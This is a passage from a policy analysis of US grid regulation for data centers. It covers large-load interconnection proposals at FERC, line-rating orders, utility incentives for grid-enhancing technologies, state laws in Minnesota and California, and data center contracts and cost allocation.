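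PJM prioritized speed over price. Gayed reports that customers on its faster services would have to cut their use within five minutes of an instruction, and that PJM now wants to offer these services to any qualifying large load, not only to those beside a power plant. The cluster in the Phoenix trial would be too slow, since it took 15 minutes to reduce its power. The London cluster cut its power by 40 percent in about a minute, but a data center that relied entirely on non-firm service might have to cut much more, with batteries or generators making up the rest.

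A customer that misses one instruction to cut its power use would lose the service for 120 days, and a second miss would end it. For a 100-megawatt data center with no other supply, 120 days without power would put more than $500 million of sales at risk, assuming $2 an hour for each kilowatt of computing. Planners could rely on a promise backed by penalties this severe, but the penalties may also deter customers who could make the cut nine times out of ten.

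Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that PJM would also study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Gayed estimates that this would be about twice as fast as the current process. It would still take much longer than the 60 to 90 days that FERC suggested for studying a load, though PJM's review would also cover generators. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that studying loads and plants together would slow down both. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that want quick connections. A joint study makes some sense because a new plant near a data center can remove the need for a line, but one change to a large project could force PJM to redo the study for all the others.

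MISO proposed a narrower fast track, a 120-day study for loads over 200 megawatts that come with new generation in the same local zone, usually a single state, according to Howland (2026), in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*. It would also charge a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee and make customers pay for upgrades even if they never build. New England's fee is $50,000, plus a $150,000 study deposit.

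SPP would let its region share the cost of upgrades for a large load up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The limit is therefore $25 million for any load of 50 megawatts or more. Other customers could bear some of the cost, but the maximum is known, and it is much lower per megawatt for a very large data center.

New England's proposal may be the next test of what FERC will let an operator require of large loads. A large load there would have to wait for its upgrades and bring new generating capacity to get firm service. Non-firm and interim loads would not count toward the capacity the region buys. The proposal resembles the plan FERC rejected in PJM, except that New England would attach the condition to a transmission service the customer selects. ISO New England's *Large Loads Integration Key Project* puts off the detailed capacity rules until 2027.

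Comments on the filings are due by about December 15, and FERC normally rules on an operator's proposal within 60 days, which would be mid-January 2027. The commission can take longer if it asks for more information.

### Federal rules on line ratings and planning

FERC has gone further on line ratings than on any other technology in the Columbia paper. Its Order 881, from December 2021, requires transmission owners to use ambient-adjusted ratings for transmission service within the next ten days and to update them every hour. The ratings must also account for the lack of sunlight at night. On a 40°C night with a light breeze, the lack of solar heating raises the limit for the wire in the earlier example from 1,030 amps to about 1,130.

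The deadline was July 2025, but PJM did not begin using the new ratings until March 2026. The order requires regional grid operators to have systems that can accept ratings updated every hour, though it does not require dynamic ratings. If a utility wants to use them, as PPL did, the control room should now be able to accept the data.

In a 2024 advance notice on dynamic line ratings, FERC considered going further by requiring ratings to reflect the sun's position and cloud cover, as well as wind on windy, congested lines. An advance notice only asks for comments, so FERC would have to issue a formal proposal and then a final rule before any utility had to act.

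Order 1920, issued in May 2024, requires regional planners to consider dynamic ratings, advanced power flow control, advanced conductors and line switching when they look for ways to meet future needs. The Columbia paper lists this duty among its near-term measures, which is optimistic because the order mainly requires plans that look at least 20 years ahead. Planners can also reject a device and still comply, as long as they considered it, and utilities build many local lines outside the regional process.

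The June 2026 orders could have more effect, because they deal with upgrades a utility is about to build for a particular customer. FERC asked why PJM's tariff should not require each study of a large load to evaluate "alternative transmission technologies", its term for GETs and similar equipment. Akin Gump reports that a study recommending conventional upgrades would have to include a "clear demonstration" of why the alternatives are not feasible. The utility would then have to justify rejecting a cheap device, not only trying one. The utility or PJM would still judge what was feasible.

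### Paying utilities a share of the savings

Utilities earn more from building, and requirements do not change that. FERC Chairman Laura Swett told a Senate committee on July 22, 2026, that the agency is looking at incentives for GETs (Howland, 2026, *FERC eyes ‘grid-enhancing technology’ incentives*). One candidate is an old proposal called shared savings, under which a utility that relieves congestion would keep part of the money saved. FERC held a workshop on it in 2021 but adopted no rule.

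PPL's project shows why supporters want it. The sensors cost about $1 million, and the rebuild they postponed would have cost about $50 million. If shareholders finance half of each project and regulators allow them a 10 percent return, they earn $2.5 million on the rebuild in the first year and $50,000 on the sensors. FERC's usual incentive is to raise the allowed return, but an extra percentage point on the sensors would add only $5,000. If shareholders instead received a tenth of the $23.5 million that PPL expected to save in a year, they would get $2.35 million, nearly as much as the return on the rebuild, and customers would keep the rest.

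The objection is that customers already pay for the lines and the engineers who run them, and a competent utility should not need a bonus to find out how much its wires can carry. PPL installed its sensors without a share of the savings, and FERC ordered ambient-adjusted ratings without offering a bonus. A reward based on congestion could also encourage a utility to let congestion on a line get worse before fixing it.

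Measuring the savings would cause constant argument. On PPL's lines, a tenth of the saving is about $600,000 if the estimate comes from PJM's planning model and $7.7 million if it comes from comparing two winters, as PPL did. A utility would prefer the second method. If FERC adopts shared savings, the grid operator or its market monitor should make the estimate, and the payments should have a cap and end after a few years.

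The case for a bonus is weakest for ordinary line ratings, where FERC can write a clear rule and check that utilities follow it. It is stronger for power flow devices and line switching, because no rule can list in advance every place where they would help, so someone has to look for those places. One reason for FERC to handle the bonus instead of the states is that it could charge everyone who benefited. PPL's own customers probably received only about 16 percent of the savings on its most congested line, so Pennsylvania's regulators would have been asking them to pay a bonus for cheaper power in Baltimore.

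## How states and utilities have acted

State regulators decide much of what a utility may earn and what a data center pays for its power. In recent years about 20 states have passed laws to encourage grid-enhancing technologies or advanced conductors, and utilities in Indiana and Michigan have signed data center contracts that the utilities expect will lower household bills. Both the laws and the contracts have to overcome the incentives created by the way utilities make money.

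### What a utility earns on a line and on sensors

US regulators typically let a utility earn 9 to 10 percent a year on the money its shareholders invest, according to Millican and colleagues. It recovers its operating costs, including software subscriptions, but makes no profit on them. Congestion costs fall mostly on its customers and on power plant owners.

In this example, a utility could relieve a full line by building a second one for $100 million or by spending $5 million on sensors and control-room software. Either would cut customers' congestion costs by $12 million a year. Shareholders finance half of either project and earn 9.5 percent, and lenders finance the other half at 5 percent. The new line lasts 40 years and the sensors last 10. The example leaves out taxes and upkeep.

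| First year | $100 million line | $5 million sensor project |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' investment | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Shareholders' profit | $4.75 million | $237,500 |
| Interest | $2.5 million | $125,000 |
| Depreciation | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Total that customers pay | $9.75 million | $862,500 |
| Customers' net saving | $2.25 million | $11.1 million |

Customers save about five times as much with the sensors as with the line. But over 40 years, shareholders would earn about $97 million on the line and only about $5 million on the sensors, even if the utility replaced the sensors every decade.

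The example is too favorable to the sensors in one respect, because a new line, unlike the sensors, would still provide its full capacity on a hot, still afternoon. It also overstates the incentive to build. Shareholders have to invest $50 million to earn the $4.75 million, and if they could earn 9.5 percent on an equally safe investment elsewhere, they would have no reason to prefer the line. The bias toward building comes from regulators allowing a higher return than investors require. If investors would accept 8 percent, the line earns them $750,000 more than they require in the first year, and the sensors earn them $37,500 more.

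Profit can't fully explain why utilities have been slow to adopt grid-enhancing technologies, because some utilities have no outside shareholders. Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, put dynamic ratings on 10 lines in 2024. It was the largest such project in the country at the time, according to *What's up with Grid Enhancing Technologies?* by the advocacy group Fresh Energy. The ratings raised capacity by 22.5 percent in winter and 50.5 percent in summer, probably compared with static ratings. But Arent and colleagues say institutional inertia also holds back publicly owned utilities, so they recommend that governments order those utilities to evaluate the technologies.

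### Utilities' own reasons for caution

The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit for power system engineers, surveyed the utilities and grid operators in its GETs user group in 2024. They use these technologies or plan to, so their doubts deserve more weight than those of companies that have never tried them. Okullo, Caspary and colleagues (2025) describe the answers in *Utility Perspectives on Making Grid-Enhancing Technologies Work*.

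Many of the doubts concern long-term planning. Federal reliability standards require planners to show that the grid could survive specified failures, and planners usually test this with a few snapshots, such as a summer peak. Because a dynamic line rating changes with the wind, a planner who assumes very little wind loses most of the benefit, and one who assumes more may have trouble defending the study to a regulator. Power flow devices and line switching allow so many arrangements of the grid that planners can't study each one in advance.

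Okullo and colleagues reply that planners already handle this kind of uncertainty when they model wind and solar plants hour by hour, and could treat line ratings the same way. This is a good answer for estimating how much fuel a device would save over a year, but it is less convincing for reliability, where planners have to know what a line can carry in the worst hour.

Other concerns are about daily operation:

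- Control-room software often needs changes before it can accept ratings that vary or devices that act automatically.
- Sensors may send data over public networks or through a supplier's cloud service, which gives attackers another way in. PPL has shown that a utility can meet the federal security standards.
- Suppliers report performance in different ways, so a utility can't easily compare products or check their claims.
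- Field crews and operators need training, and standard X-ray inspection can miss fractures in some advanced conductors.
- Switching lines can upset the financial contracts that power companies use to protect themselves against congestion costs.

Utilities also worry about recovering their costs, because a regulator used to approving lines and substations may not know how to treat a pilot project or a yearly software fee. Many utilities oppose a universal requirement to consider GETs. They told ESIG that it could become a "check-the-box" exercise that takes engineers away from more urgent work.

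### What the Minnesota and California laws produced

The number of states with such laws depends on the date and the definition. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Advanced Transmission Technologies Can Help States Meet Growing Energy Demand* (2026) counts at least 20 by June 2026, and WRI's *US State Legislation on Advanced Transmission Technologies* counts 23 by the end of July. Most of the laws require a study of the technologies. Minnesota and California passed laws in 2024 and now have results.

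Minnesota's law applies to companies that own more than 750 miles of transmission line in the state. Every two years they have to list the places where lines were congested for at least 168 hours a year, or the ten costliest places if that makes a longer list. For each place, they estimate what GETs would cost and how soon the savings would repay it. If the payback is within the five-year limit set by the state's regulator, they have to propose a schedule for installing the equipment.

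Eight utilities filed the first report together in the fall of 2025. They found 66 congested places on the grid and 12 projects that met the limit. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission put the report on its May 28, 2026 agenda and ordered the utilities to go ahead with all 12 projects. Most of the projects should pay for themselves in about 1.3 years on average.

The law went further than some legislators had described, because it requires the commission to order the approved plans into effect. In committee hearings, those legislators said they wanted an analysis and did not mean to make anyone use GETs, according to *Minnesota Looks to Grid Enhancing Technologies as a New Tool*, an article by the law firm Taft. The law lets utilities recover the full cost with their normal return, which does little to change their incentives. At a payback of 1.3 years, $1 million of equipment saves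 customers about $770,000 a year, while shareholders would earn $47,500 on it in the first year under the assumptions in the earlier example.

The Minnesota savings are still projections. The number of projects may also be too low, because the utilities did not fully evaluate power flow control or line switching, according to *Planning with ATTs and State Law Compliance* (Zimmerman, 2026). Zimmerman runs a trade association for makers of advanced conductors, so he presumably wants more projects. Still, even on a generous reading of the report, GETs aren't cost-effective in many congested places, and the utilities marked only seven more for further analysis.

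California's law requires utilities to study GETs every two years and new conductors every four, with the first studies due by January 1, 2026, S&P Global (2024) reported. The utilities send the results to the state's grid operator and do not have to build anything. Zimmerman summarizes what the three large utilities found:

| Utility | Dynamic ratings | New conductors | Power flow control | Line switching |
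|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California Edison | 9 circuits | 56 projects | None | None |
| Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) | 14 lines | 6 lines | None | None |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | Software-only ratings | 1 of 5 projects | 1 feasible but too costly | None |

The columns are empty partly because of how the utilities searched. For power flow control and switching, PG&E examined only ten upgrades that it was already considering for reliability. It rejected all ten because the lines had no parallel route or the parallel route had no spare capacity. Yet PG&E was also installing power flow devices in San Jose, where data centers need more power, and expected them to add more than 100 megawatts of capacity by the summer of 2026. If PG&E had started with the most congested lines in its whole network, it might well have found more places where such devices would help.

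San Diego Gas & Electric rejected its one feasible power flow project because of its cost, without estimating the benefits. This resembles the box-checking that utilities warned ESIG about, although here the utilities chose the narrow method themselves. WRI recommends that states set the method of analysis in advance, require utilities to share data, and hire outside contractors to do the studies.

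Other states attach the requirement to decisions that utilities already make. In Ohio, a utility must evaluate these technologies when it applies to build or expand a line, and it must submit plans for the cost-effective ones, according to RMI's *Advanced Transmission Technologies*. The utility therefore has to consider the cheaper option while it could still replace the line. Indiana added its requirement to utilities' long-term resource plans starting in 2026. Colorado lawmakers passed a similar planning bill in April, but the governor's office had not committed to signing it, Plautz (2026) reported in *States seek ways to coax utilities into making the grid more efficient*.

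Few states have tried paying utilities more for grid-enhancing technologies (GETs). A New York bill would have raised the allowed return on projects that relieved congestion more cheaply than conventional equipment, but it did not pass.

### Projects that no state ordered

Some utilities have upgraded their grids for their own reasons. Entergy put dynamic ratings on lines in Texas, Louisiana and Arkansas in January 2026. Georgia Power has chosen 21 power flow modules for its 230-kilovolt circuits and expects to install more in 2028. The Kansas and Missouri utility Evergy replaced the wires on a 32-mile line, and the project paid for itself in 14 months through lower congestion costs, according to Okullo and colleagues.

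Line switching in the Midwest has grown beyond the single $57 million case in the March Columbia paper. MISO now estimates that the changes its customers requested saved $113 million in 2025 and another $55.5 million in January and part of February 2026, Zimmerman reports. MISO's estimate for 2024 was $24 million or more, but it has since changed its method, so part of the increase may come from better counting. The 2025 savings are small, about $2.50 for each person in the region, but the grid operator's estimate shows that they did not depend on one unusually successful case.

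Alliant Energy, a utility in Iowa and Wisconsin, says such changes have saved its customers over $30 million since 2021. Alliant buys power, so it has its own reason to look for such changes.

### Paying for results in Britain and New York

Performance-based regulation ties a utility's earnings to results. Britain has the most developed version, called RIIO. The regulator, Ofgem, sets an allowance for several years that covers both construction and operating costs. A company that delivers what it promised for less keeps part of the difference and returns the rest to customers. This removes much of the bias toward building, because the company gains as much from saving a pound on a new line as from saving a pound on anything else.

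The allowance is difficult to set. If Ofgem allows £100 million and a company finds a way to do the work for £90 million, the company and its customers might gain £5 million each. But if the work never needed more than £90 million, the company still collects its £5 million, and customers have paid for an improvement that did not happen. Ofgem depends heavily on the company's own figures to tell these cases apart.

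Millican and colleagues find some evidence that RIIO has kept costs down, but they call the results mixed and note that British institutions differ a good deal from American ones. National Grid has installed both dynamic ratings and power flow devices under RIIO. This is encouraging, but RIIO may not be the reason, since PPL installed its sensors under ordinary US regulation.

New York began the best-known American attempt, Reforming the Energy Vision, in 2014. Millican and colleagues say its record is still being assessed more than a decade later, so it offers little support for either side.

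Arent and colleagues also describe price caps, under which a regulator limits what a utility may charge for transmission over several years and the utility keeps any savings. A cap would make the $5 million sensors more attractive to the utility than the $100 million line. It could also encourage the utility to do nothing, because customers pay for congestion through energy prices, which the cap does not cover.

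### Data center contracts in Indiana and Michigan

NIPSCO, a utility in northern Indiana, expects its agreements with Amazon to save residential customers $7 to $9 a month by 2032, or $84 to $108 a year. That is about 25 to 30 times the maximum household savings from grid-enhancing technologies in the MIT study.

DTE's projected reduction of up to 8 percent would be about $12 a month on an average US household bill. Michigan regulators approved DTE's contracts for a large data center in December 2025, with conditions to better protect other customers.

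Other customers gain only if the data center pays more than the extra cost of serving it, even if it later uses less power or leaves. Minimum payments, owed whether or not it uses the power, and fees for leaving early help ensure this. Utilities can also ask for collateral, such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a parent company guarantee, to draw on if the data center fails to pay.

How much protection these give depends on the numbers. In a hypothetical case, a utility builds $1 billion of plants and lines for one data center, at a cost of $100 million a year for 20 years. The contract lasts 15 years and requires a minimum payment of 80 percent, an exit fee equal to the remaining minimum payments, and $300 million of collateral.

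| What happens | Unpaid cost without protection | What the contract recovers | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data center uses half its power for one year | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| It leaves after 5 years and pays the exit fee | $1.5 billion | $800 million | $700 million |
| It goes bankrupt after 5 years | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| It leaves when the contract ends | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |

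The last column shows the worst case, in which nobody else wants the capacity. At present, a utility in PJM could probably find another buyer quickly. But if demand for AI computing fell, many data centers might leave at about the same time, and there would be few buyers. A bankrupt company also can't pay an exit fee, so the contract recovers the least when the utility most needs the money. A guarantee from a company like Amazon is therefore worth much more than one from a developer with a single site.

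### Harvard's objection and the utilities' reply

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings on data center rates for *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). According to Millican and colleagues, Martin and Peskoe questioned whether regulators can keep data centers' energy costs out of other customers' bills and called for transparent contract terms and rigorous review.

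Customers share many grid costs, and there is no single correct way to divide them. If new lines cost $100 million a year, and data centers account for 20 percent of peak demand and 30 percent of energy use, they owe $20 million when the cost is divided by peak demand and $30 million when it is divided by energy use. Both methods are defensible, and a utility could say under either that data centers pay their full share.

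If the data centers cut their power by a quarter during the peak hour used to divide the costs, they would owe about $16 million instead of $20 million. Other customers would pay the $4 million difference unless the utility had built less because of the cut.

Utilities can point to Berkeley Lab's data, which show that average prices generally fell in fast-growing states. NIPSCO's arrangement also addresses some of the Harvard criticism. It places the power plants for very large customers in a separate company, GenCo, which makes the cost of those plants easier to trace, though it does less to make the cost of shared transmission lines traceable.

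Past rates give the critics some support. Household electricity prices have risen faster than business prices since 2019, and Millican and colleagues attribute the gap partly to methods of dividing costs that have favored large commercial users. The cost of local wires probably explains some of the gap too, because households depend on them more than large customers do.

The utilities that project the savings also profit from the deals. Under the assumptions used for the $100 million line, $1 billion of new plants and lines would earn shareholders $47.5 million in the first year, whether or not household bills fell. Regulators therefore have a reason to check the projections, which they can do only if they and consumer advocates can see the contracts.

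No savings have been realized yet, and NIPSCO's target date is still six years away. Berkeley Lab warned that the new rates may not protect other customers enough. Millican and colleagues do not say whether either saving is a reduction from today's bill or from a higher future one. If a household's bill would otherwise rise by $20 a month, a saving of $8 still leaves it paying $12 more than today.

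### Fees and emergency cuts in Texas

Texas set rules for all large customers by law instead of leaving them to individual contracts. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, led to the fee of about $50,000 per megawatt described earlier, a requirement for financial security, and a queue that favors projects ready to build. The law is about large electricity users, although Millican and colleagues discuss it as a reform of the queue for power plants.

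For a 500-megawatt data center, the fee is $25 million. A serious developer can afford that, since at $2 an hour for each kilowatt of computing, the data center would bring in that much revenue in about 25 hours. A developer who files the same project in five places would owe $125 million, most of it for sites it would not use. By discouraging duplicate requests, the fee should make demand forecasts more accurate, which would help other customers even if the fee paid for no power lines.

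Texas and Indiana have also moved to require large customers to be ready to cut their power use in grid emergencies, according to *States Can Get More Out of the Grid They Already Have* (Jane 2026), an opinion article by a former White House climate official. FERC rejected PJM's attempt to impose such cuts partly because it intruded on the states' authority. Indiana has that authority over its own retail customers, and FERC doesn't regulate rates on most of the Texas grid. If data centers would rather pay for firm service than volunteer to be flexible, a state law may be the only way to make them cut their use before other customers lose power.
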